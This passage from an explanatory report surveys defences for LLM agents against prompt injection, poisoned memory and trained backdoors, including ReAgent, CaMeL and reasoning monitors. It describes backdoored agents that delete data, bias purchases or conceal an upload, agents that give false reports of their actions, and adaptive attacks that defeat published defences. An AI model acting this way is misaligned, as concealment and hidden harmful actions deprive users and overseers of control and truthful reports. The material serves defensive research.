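These checks work best when the harmful action is unrelated to the task, such as a payment during a search for hotels. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. One was marking an urgent message as read when the user had asked about urgent messages. Marking messages as read is common when sorting mail, so a judge that considers only the type of action may approve it. To detect the harm, the judge would have to take into account the message's urgency and the user's request. A system that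 reviews only high-risk calls might never examine the action.

The judge can also approve an action because it has the same false information as the agent, as happened in most of Choi and colleagues' tests with falsified data. A check on tool calls also can't prevent the agent from leaving the deadline out of the summary, because that isn't a tool call.

### Comparing thoughts, actions and the request

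Li and colleagues designed a defence for agents with backdoors, called ReAgent. It uses the agent's own model to make two comparisons:

1. At each step, it compares the agent's written reasoning with its action, and raises an alarm if they don't match.
2. When the task is finished, it asks the model to work out from the reasoning alone what the user must have requested. It then compares this reconstructed request with the real one.

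The first comparison is meant to catch backdoors that change only the action. The second is meant to catch those that also change the reasoning, because the reconstructed request may then include something the user never asked for.

Li and colleagues trained backdoors into agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The backdoors made the agents delete text files, delete database rows, or always buy Adidas when the user wanted sneakers. Each range of results below covers all three models.

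| Task | Missed when only the action changed | Missed when the reasoning changed too | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing files | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Managing a database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

ReAgent did better in every case than three existing defences, each of which missed at least 46% of the harmful behaviour. In a further file-management test with GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% and raised false alarms 6% of the time.

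In one comparison, asking the model to explain its judgements reduced false alarms from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%. The explanations also let the user see which command caused an alarm and dismiss the alarm if the command was harmless.

Even so, at a false alarm rate of 5%, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would get about one false alarm a day. Users might start to dismiss these alarms as readily as they approve permission requests. ReAgent also makes the second comparison only after the agent has finished, which is too late to prevent a deletion.

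Li and colleagues found backdoors difficult to detect in shopping tasks because buying Adidas sneakers is a reasonable way to fulfil a request for sneakers. The agent should have compared other brands, but neither its reasoning nor its purchase clearly contradicts the request. A backdoored email assistant that marks a notice as read while sorting the inbox might escape detection for the same reason.

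A more basic weakness is that Li and colleagues assume a backdoored model can still analyse its own reasoning properly. Their backdoors followed earlier designs, which didn't anticipate this defence. An attacker who controls training could also try to teach the model to pass the comparisons. Using a separate model as the judge would make this harder.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

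The checks above all depend on recognising something suspicious. A developer can instead design the agent so that text from outside can't choose its actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to do this:

| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results |
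| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and ordinary software runs it |
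| Context minimisation | The system removes text, such as the user's original prompt, once the model no longer needs it |

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code patterns. In the email example, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that lists the unread messages, asks a second model which ones are urgent, and returns a summary.
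2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the messages as variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The second model reads the messages. It can return text but can't call tools.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the values in the call came from and whether the developer's security rules allow them to be used in this way.

The attacker's marketing email reaches only the second model. The program has no step that marks messages as read, so the email can't cause any to be marked. But if the second model reads the whole inbox at once, the email might still persuade it to leave the deadline out of the summary, and the user would then miss the deadline.

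The map-reduce pattern could prevent this. If a separate model call judged each message, the marketing email could affect only the verdict on itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that looks for invoices, where a malicious file could at most be wrongly classed as an invoice.

In another of their examples, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can change the email's text.

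### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. More recent tests also found very few successful attacks, but a larger cost. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents, with one agent handing out the work. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

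| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all relied on one agent passing untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents send instructions and data separately and using software to keep tool results out of the instructions.

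On 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark, run without attacks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Extending CaMeL across agents reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

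Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL because its planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. An ordinary agent can change its approach after an unexpected result, but CaMeL's planner has to anticipate the possible results. The researchers therefore had to add the exact format of every tool's output to the tool's description. Stricter settings can reduce the number of completed tasks further, as in Choi and colleagues' tests.

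For the strongest models, the benchmark shows little gain from this trade-off, because almost no attacks succeeded even without CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may depend on the attacks in the benchmark and doesn't show that the model would resist stronger ones. CaMeL's main benefit is protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which matters more for an agent that can make payments than for one that only searches for restaurants.

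CaMeL still lets data influence which part of a program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer and finds that false visual cues can make an agent take a dangerous branch of its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence, but does not resolve how to check the meaning of free text or the hidden effects of a request that looks valid.

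### What these designs do to a backdoor

Beurer-Kellner's and Peters-Gill's groups designed and tested these systems for prompt injection. The same separation should also limit some backdoors, depending on where the trigger appears.

If the trigger is a supplier's name in the inbox, the planning model never receives it. The model that reads the inbox does, but it has no tools, so its backdoor can't mark a message as read or upload a file. If the trigger is in the user's request, or is a date given to the planning model, that model's backdoor can put the harmful call into the program. CaMeL would then run the call unless a security rule prohibited it. For example, a rule against sending passwords to unknown addresses might stop *SilentCall*'s upload. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without security rules, so their results don't show how well such rules would work.

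None of this stops a model from making false statements. A backdoored model can read the supplier's notice and report that it isn't urgent, and the program will then leave the notice out of the summary as instructed. Separating the messages helps with the marketing email but not here, because the trigger is in the notice itself. A second, unrelated model reading the same messages might disagree, or the user could check the inbox.

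### Reading the reasoning and training agents to report

ReAgent looks for mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions. A reasoning monitor can look more broadly for signs that an agent is following someone else's instructions. In the email example, the agent might write that one message contains an instruction to mark another as read, which would be clear evidence of an injection.

Dziemian and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's reasoning difficult in practice because the reasoning is long and complicated. This is a serious obstacle for people but less so for software. Access to the reasoning is a bigger problem. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions (11.5%) in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data contained any separate reasoning, and half of those passages were no longer than 40 characters. Leading providers withhold the raw reasoning, so they can monitor it more easily than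 their customers can.

A monitor with full access can still miss an attack, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its answer. The reasoning may also look normal because the agent has accepted false information, or because an attacker trained the model to write plausible reasoning. ReAgent detected between half and nearly all of the harmful actions, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters, though the results come from older and smaller models.

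Developers can also train an agent to report its own violations, for example by rewarding it when its account matches an independent record of what it did. Agents often gave false reports in Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, so there seems to be plenty of room for improvement.

*SilentCall* trained agents to stay silent about an upload that the original models usually mentioned, which is evidence that training strongly affects disclosure. Training agents to disclose their actions might work equally well in the situations it covers, but it can't easily cover a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know. Someone who fine-tunes the model later could also undo this training.

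An injected agent that mistook the attacker's text for the user's request could honestly report that it had followed its instructions. Self-reporting is therefore more useful when the agent must list every change it made, whether or not it considers the change a violation.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Some of the defences were for prompt injection and others were for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful material from the model. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

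To automate the attacks, the researchers used a program that produced candidate attacks, scored them against the defended system, and kept and revised the most promising. They used several versions of this search and ran a contest with more than 500 people. They assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take.

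The defences included three that change the prompt and three that train the model:

| Defence | What it does | Intended mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text | Injection |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injection |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | Jailbreaks |
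| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Jailbreaks |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Injection |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Injection |

The AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. An automated search raised the success rate to more than 95% against both. Contestants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. The RPO defence failed in 96% to 98% of cases, depending on the search method.

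Repeating the user's request helps little if the attacker can make the injected task look like part of that request. Any defence that relies on a model's judgement of what serves the user, including Task Shield, probably has the same weakness. ReAgent also relies on a model's judgement. Until someone tests both defences against injected tasks disguised in this way, their published results are evidence only about the particular attacks tested.

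A real attacker may have fewer chances to adapt. Someone who sends an email to a stranger's assistant usually can't see how the assistant responded or try thousands of versions. But they can often buy the same product and practise on their own account.

Later work has not reversed this result for defences that depend on the model. Dziemian and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that adaptive attacks and human testers were still getting past proposed defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues make a stronger but narrower claim for CaMeL, that no wording in an email can add a tool call to the program if the software works correctly and the user's request is genuine. More computing power wouldn't help an attacker do so, and they would have to look for errors in the software or settle for changing the content of permitted actions.

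### Each defence against the three causes

Poisoned memory needs separate defences because a false entry looks like the user's preference by the time the agent acts on it, and a check that treats it as one will approve the action. CaMeL would have the same problem if its planning model read the memory as trusted text. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* recommends labelling each entry with its source, keeping content separate from memory, asking the user to confirm sensitive entries, and logging what the agent saves. In the email example, the user could then reject the note about the supplier when the assistant tried to save it.

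The entries in this table combine the test results above with what follows from each design. Researchers have not tested every combination.

| Defence | Injected text | Poisoned memory | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent record of actions | Reveals the action but doesn't prevent it | Reveals the later action, and the false entry if it logs what the agent saves | Reveals the action but not the trigger or a false statement |
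| Check of each action against the request | Prevents many unrelated actions and misses those that resemble the task | Misses actions that fit the false preference | May prevent unrelated actions and misses biased choices |
| Comparison of thoughts, actions and request (ReAgent) | May reveal a task the user never set | May miss actions that fit the false preference | Revealed 52% to 98% of harmful behaviour in the main tests |
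| CaMeL and similar designs | Prevent text from adding actions but not from changing content | Prevent added actions only if the system treats memory as untrusted | Prevent some actions when the trigger is in untrusted text, but not false statements |
| Reasoning monitor | Reveals the attack if the agent's reasoning refers to it | May reveal which entry the agent relied on, but not that it is false | Misses a backdoor that comes with plausible reasoning |
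| Training to self-report | May reveal the action, especially if the agent must list every change | May reveal the action but not the false entry | Misses a backdoor trained to stay silent |
| Source labels and confirmation for new memories | Don't affect the current task | Can prevent the agent from saving the false entry | Have no effect |
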